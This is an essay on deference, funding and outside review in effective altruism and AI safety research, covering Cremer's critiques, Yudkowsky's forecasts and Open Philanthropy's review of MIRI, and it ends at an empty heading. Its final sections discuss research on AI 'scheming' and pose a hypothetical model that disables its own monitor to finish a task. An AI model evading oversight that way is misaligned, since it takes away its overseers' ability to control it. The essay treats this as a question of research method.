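In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, drawing on five years in effective altruism, gave an early and detailed account of how the movement might lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Her *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* argues that organizations prefer to hire and fund "value-aligned" people because people who already agree work together more smoothly, which serves the movement's goal of getting the most good out of each dollar. Cremer found no definition of the term and concluded that it meant sharing enough of the movement's accepted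 values, methods and habits. People who share all of those, she argued, probably share blind spots too. Leaders then choose the next recipients and employees for the same alignment, so the pool of people likely to spot a shared mistake keeps shrinking.

She thought the movement's admiration for intelligence made this worse. Members described certain leaders, most of them at central organizations, as intimidatingly clever. When a leader's decision seems wrong, the mistake could be the leader's or the observer's, so anyone who objects risks looking slow. Objecting to a widely held belief is much riskier than making small technical corrections, which even show off the critic's skill.

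Cremer also noticed people trusting that the reasons for the movement's priorities were in secret Google documents that leaders shared among themselves. One reader had heard similar talk about very long documents on AI strategy inside OpenAI and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another agreed that people trusted MIRI's conclusions partly because of reasoning they had never seen, and thought this was bad, but had noticed it only with MIRI. An outsider deciding whether to donate to such an organization could do little except defer.

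Cremer's statistical evidence was about moral philosophy. In surveys of effective altruists from 2014 to 2019, between 64 and 81 percent favored consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right, compared with 23 percent of professional philosophers. One commenter pointed out that a movement devoted to achieving the best results would naturally attract consequentialists. People with the same moral theory can also disagree about whether a lab's research is any good. Cremer admitted that data on how differently members think was sparse, and that much of her case rested on her own impressions.

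The replies were mostly friendly, and several people agreed that the movement was too insular. One respondent thought the deference Cremer described was much more common on the edges of the movement than among those doing the work. Another compared the people working on long-term risks to an interest group, whose members can think alike if they only lobby for one concern but would need much more diversity if they were going to decide humanity's future. A third noted that machine learning and philosophy also treat their pioneers with awe. Cremer, who had never claimed the behavior was unusual, replied that it was harmful given the movement's ambitions. She favored a middle level of respect for leaders, because a community with too little forms beliefs slowly and can't reward good work with reputation.

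One suggestion from that discussion would take almost no effort to follow. When people mention that someone respected believes a claim, they could also give that person's reason, so that listeners can argue with it.

*Doing EA Better* extended Cremer's argument by distinguishing "shallow" from "deep" critiques. Shallow critiques propose adjustments, such as rating a program 12 percent higher, in language the movement already uses. Deep critiques question the movement's basic assumptions or prominent people, or sound as though an outsider wrote them. The authors thought the movement was very open to shallow critiques and resistant to deep ones.

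An entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry did not win a prize. Another person posted evidence for being wary of Bankman-Fried, received many downvotes and eventually deleted the comment. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and his fortune turned out to rest on fraud.

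The case shows that a correct warning can fail to get attention, but not how often this happens or why. Contest judges may reject a deep critique because it is deep or because they think it is poorly argued, and the rejection looks the same either way. A commenter who had written a harsh critique of GiveWell asked which other critics had suffered serious consequences. The authors answered that few examples would exist because a chilling effect stops people from publishing. That is a fair reply, but it means that a lack of examples can never count against their claim. A better test would be an anonymous survey asking grantees whether they had held back a criticism of a funder in the past year.

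### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk should get no more weight than those of any other smart person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel thought deference was reasonable in general, especially for beginners. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay treating death from misaligned AI as almost certain. It contained few new arguments but caused a strong reaction, which Garfinkel took as evidence that people were influenced by who had written it.

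He supported this with a list of predictions that he thought had been dramatic and overconfident:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
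- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few key insights and build an AI that could then rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent, using arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.

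Only the first two have clearly failed. On the third, Garfinkel argued that later progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. He called his examples cherry-picked, said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, and estimated about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

Another AI safety researcher objected that people who work on new problems inevitably have mixed records. He argued that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. Yudkowsky had worked out the case for AI risk long before others took it seriously, and the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward his views over the following decade. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but would correct for that and still give his general outlook more weight than almost anyone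 else's. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities mattered less. He warned that Garfinkel's method favors people who say little, or who repeat the average opinion of their peers, over those who think for themselves in public.

Garfinkel replied that being original and being accurate are different skills. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously may have been too quick to believe it, and may later be too attached to it to notice problems. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously, and the open question was whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent. Funders need an estimate to decide how much to spend on AI compared with, say, pandemics. But he conceded that his post had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's strengths against his mistakes, and that its central claim was "importantly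 under-supported".

Garfinkel is more convincing about whose probabilities to adopt, and his critic about where to look for new ideas. Evaluating organizations takes a somewhat different skill. Someone can see a danger decades early, or forecast it accurately, without being good at telling which of two research teams will make progress on it. A donor who follows Yudkowsky's rankings on Lightcone Commons would learn more from the results of projects Yudkowsky has backed than from either side's list.

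### Whom people say they follow

In October 2022, Clarke and McCaffary surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong for *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). They asked respondents to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive.

The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent views and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast at Open Philanthropy. Each appeared at least twice as often as any other answer. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. The order changed a little when Clarke and McCaffary gave three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, but the overall picture stayed the same.

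Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as an Open Philanthropy cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions. Three of the five most-followed people had ties to the field's largest funder. Karnofsky had run it, and Christiano had been one of its technical advisors. An applicant who disagreed with the funder's forecast might therefore have found that many potential colleagues and reviewers had taken their forecasts from the same source. The survey cannot show why people followed Cotra, but her position and her published analysis, one of the most detailed available, probably both helped.

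The sample is weak because anyone could respond, 91 volunteers don't represent the forums' users, and the survey didn't ask whether respondents worked in AI safety. Respondents could also interpret "independent view" differently, and someone who had read one report carefully might have counted its conclusion as their own. Commenters suspected that people like to claim, even to themselves, that they think independently. If so, respondents deferred more than they reported. On the other hand, Clarke was surprised by how many different people respondents named.

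### When deferring makes sense

*Deference Culture in EA* uses the example of trusting a mechanic to explain why "defer less" is good advice for some people and bad advice for others. A driver who has never looked under the hood should usually trust the mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours on engines may know more than the local mechanic about a rare part and should trust him less. A first-year student who rejects the consensus on AI risk after a weekend's reading probably doesn't provide a useful check on anyone.

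Deference also saves work. If 50 small donors each spent 40 hours investigating the same lab, they would use about a year of one person's full-time work, and all would ask the lab's staff the same questions. It makes more sense for one or two of them to investigate and the rest to follow. Organizations also need another kind of deference, in which people carry out decisions they would not have made themselves. A group can't act if every member reopens every question.

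Deference to specialists is easier to defend on factual questions than on questions of value, and grant decisions usually involve both. A specialist is more likely to know whether a lab ran its experiments properly. But the choice between funding a campaign to halt AI development and funding a team that works with the companies depends partly on how much risk a person will accept for the benefits of AI, and a specialist's opinion on that deserves less special weight.

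AI safety donors rarely get the kind of feedback that lets drivers drop a bad mechanic after a few failed repairs. People who always defer also get less practice at judging for themselves, so their community may have few people who can replace its experts or notice their mistakes.

### Disagreement among experts

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked each what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what the field should do, and what mistakes the field had made. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, which suggests that not everyone in the field simply repeats a few leaders.

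Seven of the 17 interviewees expected human-level AI to resemble the large language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the classic story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought a very rapid jump in AI abilities was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The numbers don't add up to 17 because the interviews were loosely structured and not everyone discussed every topic.

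Respondents also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some thought support for the leading AI companies had encouraged a race, while others criticized calls for a pause in development. Several of their complaints, including insularity and too little independent thought, matched those of Cremer and the anonymous authors. Many respondents criticized MIRI, so at least this group did not treat its founder's opinions as doctrine.

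McLean's design probably made the field look more divided than it was. He selected participants partly for diversity of opinion and asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. That is a good way to learn what experts think on reflection, but not how they vote on a grant after a colleague they admire has spoken. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample also left out the people most likely to defend its views. Everyone he asked already thought that AI might pose an existential risk, so they could disagree a great deal while hardly disputing that premise.

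Donors who can't judge a lab's research can partly make up for this by asking two people who are known to disagree about AI, and taking a recommendation more seriously if both make it. This works only if the two didn't form their opinions of the lab by talking to each other.

### Why critics keep quiet

In December 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher, published a paper criticizing the methods of their own field. Cremer described the experience in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). They had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be skeptical. She wrote that the two had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", and that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend funders and Open Philanthropy or others might stop supporting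 people who criticized central figures. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Others thanked them privately but asked not to be named.

Several funders replied in comments on that page. MacAskill said he was excited to fund serious criticism and gave his email address. A grantmaker named Nick wrote that such criticism would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter wrote that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in paying for critiques. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had heard many private conversations among leaders and funders, also thought the fears were unwarranted.

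These promises have some value, because anyone who broke one would have to explain why. But a funder can turn down a critic for many reasons, and the critic rarely learns which one was decisive. One commenter thought the paper was poorly argued and asked whether the threat to its authors' funding was real. He argued that funders should eventually stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, but admitted that a funder who holds the dominant view would find it hard to tell a wrong criticism from one that merely contradicts that view. Others replied that funders should judge the quality of the research, never its conclusions. Both sides would reject a sloppy critic, so an outsider who hears of a rejection can't tell which principle the funder followed.

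Fear of losing funding can keep people from criticizing publicly even if the fear is mistaken. A researcher might live on a $100,000 grant and have only one realistic source for the next one. If she thinks a critical post has a 5 percent chance of losing her the renewal, publishing it has an expected cost of $5,000, in addition to the time it takes. The whole field would benefit if she is right, but she alone bears the risk. Even a funder that has never punished anyone for criticism needs to convince her that the chance is close to zero.

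The group that posted *Doing EA Better* as ConcernedEAs expects to stay anonymous until there are "costly signals" that deep criticism won't hurt a person's career. A funder could send such a signal by giving multi-year grants to some of its critics and letting them disclose the grants. Reassuring comments under a post require much less commitment, which is partly why they don't convince people.

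Critics are also unpaid. *Doing EA Better* was 20,000 words of unpaid work by people who mostly lived on insecure grants, or on savings while they applied for more grants. One critic who had taken a list of reforms to MacAskill admitted that it needed more detail, but would spend free time on it only if somebody seemed interested. The critic reported that MacAskill's team never followed up. The proposal therefore stayed vague, which made it easier to ignore.

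An organization can have a paid employee answer its critics, drawing on unpublished facts and writing as much as necessary, or it can decline to answer. Green-Lowe complained that the big funders who turned down his Center for AI Policy had not explained why they considered research more valuable than advocacy. He had to guess at their reasons, and suspected that they favored researchers like themselves. He quoted Open Philanthropy's 2016 warning that its approach could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people".

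Green-Lowe knew that the funders consulted outsiders about politics, but he doubted that this helped much. Based on private conversations, he believed that many of these advisers were junior people new to Washington and that friendship influenced whose advice counted. He also said that a grantmaker who overrules her manager on an adviser's recommendation may damage her career, while ignoring the adviser has no consequences for her because nobody outside can see whose advice she followed.

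Green-Lowe blamed bias only after rejecting every objective reason he considered for preferring research, but a funder who accepted even one of those reasons could favor research without being biased. Funders' silence doesn't prove bias either, because they also have ordinary reasons not to argue in public with people they have turned down. One grant manager told Green-Lowe that complaints like his could make it harder to recruit the politically experienced staff he wanted, and he admitted that this was possible. Although he had little left to lose, he had already softened his criticism by moving his assessments of individual grantmakers into a separate document that left out their names.

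His case also points to a selection bias in public criticism of funders. Grantees who are satisfied or hope for renewal have little reason to criticize a funder under their own names, while rejected applicants have a grievance and less to lose. Readers who discount complaints from rejected applicants will therefore discount much of the signed criticism.

### Critics without names

In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega published critiques of Redwood Research and of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the first, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega said that its members included a senior technical researcher with more than four years' experience and a junior one, that signing would be "professionally unwise", and that readers should not assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain. Open Philanthropy had granted Redwood about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, so criticizing Redwood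 meant questioning the largest funder's judgment. Omega reported spending at least 50 hours on the Redwood post, and later wished it had also shown the final version to reviewers outside Redwood, who would have caught some mistakes. When discussing the Conjecture post, Omega agreed that it should have said more explicitly that the staff's limited research record was a reason for its skepticism, and promised to update the post. Under *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter whom the group called Oli, apparently Habryka, wrote that he disagreed quite strongly with both critiques. But he wanted more people to scrutinize organizations after the FTX collapse, and he offered feedback on future posts.

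Others objected to the anonymity itself. In *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a critic accepted it for whistleblowing and very sensitive matters but invoked the right to face one's accuser. He was especially troubled that anonymous authors could suggest that an organization stop hiring and raising money until it answered them, which he called an obvious opening for abuse. He asked Omega to disclose its members' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest.

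An unsigned critique can hide the same conflicts of interest that readers worry about in grantmakers. The author might work for a rival lab, have been rejected for a job at the organization, or have quarreled with its founder. Readers also can't tell whether three anonymous critiques came from three people or one, or check whether the author's earlier criticisms held up. Anonymous authors have less reason to be careful, because being wrong doesn't hurt their reputation.

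A critic's anonymity matters less when readers can check the claim. Anyone with the skill can check whether a published experiment used the wrong baseline, so the critic's name adds little. But if an anonymous critic claims that a lab treats its junior staff badly, readers have to decide whether to believe somebody they know nothing about. Donors should therefore give an anonymous post nearly full weight on points they can check, and treat the rest as a reason to ask the organization and its former employees.

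Anonymous authors could still state whether any of them has worked for, applied to or competed with the organization, much as a funder could disclose a tie without naming the relationship. In a small field, however, a few such details may identify a person. A trusted third party could instead confirm the authors' experience and conflicts privately and publish only a short statement, though it would have to be independent of the same funders.

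SFF's anonymous recommenders have more power than Omega, since they can direct grants and Omega could only try to persuade its readers. Unlike Omega's readers, the funder knows who its recommenders are and can drop them. But a rejected applicant can't check an anonymous recommender for conflicts of interest, just as a lab that Omega has criticized can't check Omega.

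## Review of the research by outside experts

Outsiders can check an AI safety organization's research more easily than the rest of its work. A donor who can't tell whether a grantmaker is favoring a friend, or whether an anonymous critic has a grudge, can still ask a professor whether a proof is correct. External review is assessment by qualified people who don't fund the organization, work for it or depend on it. Journals and academic conferences routinely arrange something similar. The fullest known case of a funder commissioning external review in AI safety is from 2016, when Open Philanthropy assessed Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

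### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI

MIRI had turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. Its main program, Agent Foundations, was a mathematical study of how an ideal machine should reason and make decisions. MIRI believed that people can't reliably make an advanced AI safe without understanding how it reasons. Its research often didn't fit any established academic subfield, so Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to judge it.

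Open Philanthropy looked at five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered among its best. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favored newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. This also avoided older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

Four of the five results dealt with "logical uncertainty". Some digits of π are so far along that nobody could ever compute them. Such a digit either is 7 or isn't, so ordinary probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, though a sensible person would say 1 in 10. MIRI wanted rules for reasoning about such facts with limited computing power. The fifth result dealt with programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs. An AI might need something similar before it could trust an improved version of itself.

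| Result | Outside reviews | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 1 | Impressive work that few people could do |
| Optimal Predictors (unfinished draft) | 2 | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | 2 | Of doubtful use |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 2 | A small advance with gaps in the proof |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | 0 | Only the funder's side reviewed it |

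Two groups of reviewers answered different questions about MIRI's research. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reproduces an email in which Nick Beckstead, the lead investigator, explained the plan. Outside academics would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's program and whether more such results would reduce the risk from AI. The division makes sense because academics can check proofs without having a view on AI catastrophes.

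Open Philanthropy commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's research, although the outside reviews it lists for each paper total only seven. Two of its four advisors (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) also reviewed each of the first four results. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and a program officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's program. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

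The advisors were experts, but they were not outsiders in the same sense as the academics. Two of them, Amodei and Christiano, had ties to Holden Karnofsky, one of the three people behind the MIRI decision. The funder later disclosed these ties alongside its OpenAI grant. The advisors also thought that safety research was most promising when it stayed close to cutting-edge machine learning, which MIRI's did not. Scientists often review rivals who favor a different approach, but a donor reading the advisors' verdict on MIRI's relevance should know about this preference.

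### What the reviewers found

The paper on HOL, a formal logic that software uses to check proofs, impressed its readers most. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the right background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that MIRI had not yet applied the method to any program that updates itself.

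The advisors were less enthusiastic about its use for safety. One called the paper about as promising as other proposed safety research. Another thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems about themselves. Neither opinion contradicts the outside reviewer's, since a result can be difficult and correct but irrelevant to safety.

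Inductive Coherence proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would respect the logical relations between them. One outside reviewer listed five objections, including that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, which is awkward for a theory meant to describe reasoning with limited computing power. The reviewer, who disclosed working on a related topic, thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer also admitted to not having looked at MIRI's other papers very carefully, and was enthusiastic about the general area.

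The online learning paper is about how a forecaster could learn whom to trust when the correct answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer found several errors in the proof of a lemma that supported the main theorem. The reviewer concluded that the proof did not establish the result as written but could probably be repaired with considerable effort. MIRI had already posted the paper online. Unlike forum readers, who comment on whatever interests them, this reviewer had agreed to go through the proof.

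The second outside reviewer of the same paper complained of hand-waving but did not identify those errors. The two reviewers also disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One cited earlier work that already covered unbounded delays, while the other believed nobody else had considered them. The funder therefore received quite different assessments of the paper's value from two qualified reviewers.

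Overall, the reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the exception of the HOL paper, and their response to Optimal Predictors was mixed. Summing up its advisors' view, Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's program was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. Some still thought that versions of the program could have significant value if pursued well.

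### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the results. Soares gave the online learning paper an 8 percent chance of a good reception from outside reviewers, a 57 percent chance of "meh" and a 35 percent chance of a bad one. He was right about the reviewers' general mood. But he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, and he gave the HOL paper a 10 percent chance of a good reception. He admitted afterwards that the faulty proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

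Soares had thought a different paper, on a problem in game theory, was the most likely to impress outsiders, and he put the chance above 40 percent. He had listed it among MIRI's top five results, but the funder did not send it to reviewers. Open Philanthropy instead counted a pair of papers as two results, though Soares regarded them as one and thought neither was compelling alone. He found it interesting that the simplest method for respecting logic and the simplest method for learning from patterns seemed incompatible, and that efforts to combine them had led to logical induction. A reviewer who read only one of the two papers had little chance to see this.

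Soares agreed with much of the criticism, including nearly all of the harshest review of the online learning paper. He traced his disagreement with the advisors to two other questions, which nobody could settle by checking the papers' math. Compared with them, he thought it would be much harder to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI people build first.

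Yudkowsky had argued in an email that the techniques that eventually make AI safe would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years struggling with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." MIRI therefore warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. That could well be true, since many good ideas look obvious once explained, but a group that had made no progress could give the same warning. Anyone who accepts the warning needs another way to judge whether a group has made progress. Soares suggested waiting to see which problems MIRI solved.

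### What the reviews could not decide

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far and its second-largest single contribution.

The reviews explain why the grant was not larger, but Open Philanthropy's reasons for making it at all concerned MIRI as an organization. MIRI was among the first to describe the problem of giving AI the right values, and its description was among the most detailed. It had inspired or helped other useful researchers, it held unusual opinions that the field might need, and some of its staff were starting to work on machine learning. Open Philanthropy also considered MIRI "particularly well-aligned" with its own values, the kind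 of reason that worried Carla Zoe Cremer. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy had similar reservations. It thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, and that MIRI had too little contact with academia. After twelve reviewers, 100 hours of study and a day-long meeting, it still considered any level of funding from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible.

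Reviewers can find an error in a proof, identify earlier work missing from a paper, or estimate how long someone else would have needed to get the same result. A budget also depends on what the staff will do next, who else would employ them, and what else the money could buy. Reviewers who see five papers know little about any of this. They can also confirm that a result is correct without being able to judge whether it matters. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, and suggested that he might understand the problems better. He was also the advisor closest to the work, so his opinion could have come from knowledge, sympathy or both.

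### A larger grant and a committee

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The total exceeded the $3 million the funder had decided against in 2016, though the yearly amount was a little smaller. One reason for the increase was that the funder had since made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding in machine learning, including by at least one of the funder's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

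One expert's enthusiasm can be good evidence when most experts would not follow the work. Suppose that good theoretical research excites one expert in five and mediocre research excites one in ten. A donor who is 50 percent confident that the research is good and asks one expert at random should become 67 percent confident if the expert is excited, but only drop to 47 percent if not. If the donor asks ten experts, good research will excite at least one of them 89 percent of the time, and mediocre research will do so 65 percent of the time. Learning only that at least one expert was excited should then raise the donor's confidence to about 58 percent. If exactly one of the ten is excited, the donor's confidence should fall to about 41 percent.

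Open Philanthropy had good reason to give this reviewer more weight than a random expert. But it neither named the reviewer nor said how many others it had asked, and donors needed both facts to judge how much weight to give the review. It did say that its advisors' opinions overall still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and a funder that makes high-risk grants can reasonably pay for that chance.

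By 2019 Open Philanthropy was using a different method for several of its largest grantees in effective altruism. According to its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations read and discussed material the grantees submitted. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It hoped this would make its decisions less idiosyncratic and make each grantee answerable to more people. It described the members as "close-in people" and warned that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

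Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists $2.65 million over two years for MIRI. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $7.7 million, an amount set by combining the committee members' judgments. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6.24 million for the same grant, perhaps because another donor paid the rest. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and it did not mention any new outside review. From 2016 to 2020, it recommended about $14.6 million in total for MIRI.

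The committee averaged the judgments of several people instead of relying on one program officer, which reduced the effect of any one person's quirks. It was not a substitute for the 2016 reviews, because it asked a different question of people who mostly already knew the grantees. The HOL reviewer could judge MIRI's paper without caring whether MIRI survived, while a committee member dividing a budget could compare MIRI with other organizations. But a group that close to the grantees is poorly placed to notice assumptions that all its members share. The funder ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two staff teams.

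### Preprints, forum posts and conferences

Most AI safety research gets a less formal review than MIRI's did in 2016. Researchers put a paper on a preprint server, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, or write a post instead. They publish a summary on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and answer comments over the next few days. Some later submit the paper to a machine learning conference.

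According to Transformer, newcomers to the Alignment Forum must earn its members' trust, usually by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A professor who has published on the same questions for years, but only in journals, therefore does not get membership on that record alone. This keeps the discussion focused and saves the moderators from weighing credentials, but it also means that insiders decide which outsiders may join.

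In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger listed reasons researchers had given him for not publishing in the usual venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The last two reasons don't imply that outside readers are unimportant. An academic co-author could supply the missing skill, and a funder could pay for the time.

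Transformer's interviews suggest that time pressure matters too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years outside frontier AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, points out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to spend on writing. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, adds that by the time of a machine learning conference, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter. The whole field shares papers this way, so a missing journal reference is less informative about an AI safety lab than it would be about a medical one.

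Conference reviewing is hard, unpaid work, and enough reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that one major conference, ICML, condemned the practice in its ethics statement. Attentive forum readers may well catch more mistakes than a tired reviewer. But nobody on a forum has to read anything, so a dull but important proof may get no comments, and its author can't tell whether readers found it sound or thought it too long to check.

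### The argument over insularity

Celia Ford's Transformer article, published in December 2025, is the most developed recent argument that this system is failing. Ford disclosed that Coefficient Giving, the magazine's main funder, also funds much of the research she discusses. She thinks AI safety researchers solved some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but created new ones. In her view, ideas don't get enough scrutiny, research gathers around a few topics, and people outside the field don't trust it. Universities are slow, but their procedures have earned scientists much public confidence, which the field gave up when it left academia.

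Her main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behavior by working out the computations inside it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. Their complaint resembles what the reviewer told MIRI about online learning in 2016. It is more useful than Hendrycks's because anyone can check it by comparing a new method with the older literature. Hendrycks was giving an opinion about motives, and he runs an organization with different priorities.

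Ford relied on interviews and examples, so her article can't show how often bad work gets through or whether universities would do better. She also reports that Google DeepMind had just pulled back from some of its interpretability work. That could mean the surge was a mistake, or that researchers can drop a fashionable approach without pressure from a journal.

Some of Transformer's readers disputed the criticism in their replies. One thought most of it was a few years out of date, since most groups that bring people into the field now recruit outside effective altruism, and cited BlueDot Impact's advertisements on LinkedIn. The same reader pointed out that companies, government institutes, startups, nonprofits and universities all do safety research now, and doubted that academia would look better in a fair comparison. Another thought the criticism hardly applied to research on AI governance.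 A blunter reader called academia captured and useless, arguing that scientists there do only the small, predictable projects that grant committees approve, and that a fast-moving field needs a closed circle to achieve anything.

Not all of the replies were hostile. Someone who runs an AI safety program agreed that the field has a startup mindset and spends too little time checking its assumptions. Another reader thought insularity mainly hurt public communication, because researchers who speak only to each other never learn to explain themselves to anyone else.

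The variety of organizations is a reasonable response to the charge that one group controls the research, but it is weaker evidence that the research gets enough scrutiny. A startup, a nonprofit and a company team can all read the same forum and the same papers, so what matters is whether anyone who doubts their shared premises ever examines their work. One reader asked for a fair comparison with academia, and that evidence is missing. Someone could collect it by taking 50 forum papers and 50 conference papers on similar topics, removing the names, and asking the same specialists to look for errors in both.

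### Scheming and the lesson of the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) applies the worry about insularity to research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Several teams reported that apes had learned signs and could combine them into something like sentences. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had led one such project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, reviewed his videotapes and concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts.

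The paper identifies similar faults in research on scheming. Researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to attribute human traits to the systems, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. The team also blamed the social setting, writing in a passage that Transformer quotes that people who sincerely worry about AI may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behavior, and that a small, overlapping set of authors from one "tight-knit community" had written most of the papers. The journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that the team wanted more rigor because they took the risk seriously.

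If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and it switches off the software that monitors it, the model might be scheming or just following a strongly worded instruction. The researchers could repeat the test with neutral wording, and again in a version where switching off the monitor doesn't help with the task. If the model disables the monitor only when told to succeed at all costs, the instruction is the likelier explanation. A reviewer from any background can ask for these comparisons.

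Researchers' ties to the AI safety community are a reason to check their work, but they aren't evidence that a particular experiment is wrong. People who have long dismissed AI risk have biases too, and may be prone to explain away a real case. Reviewing the methods first, and asking about the authors only if the evidence can't settle the matter, lets reviewers identify flaws such as a missing control condition regardless of who the authors' friends are.

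### What outside review exists now

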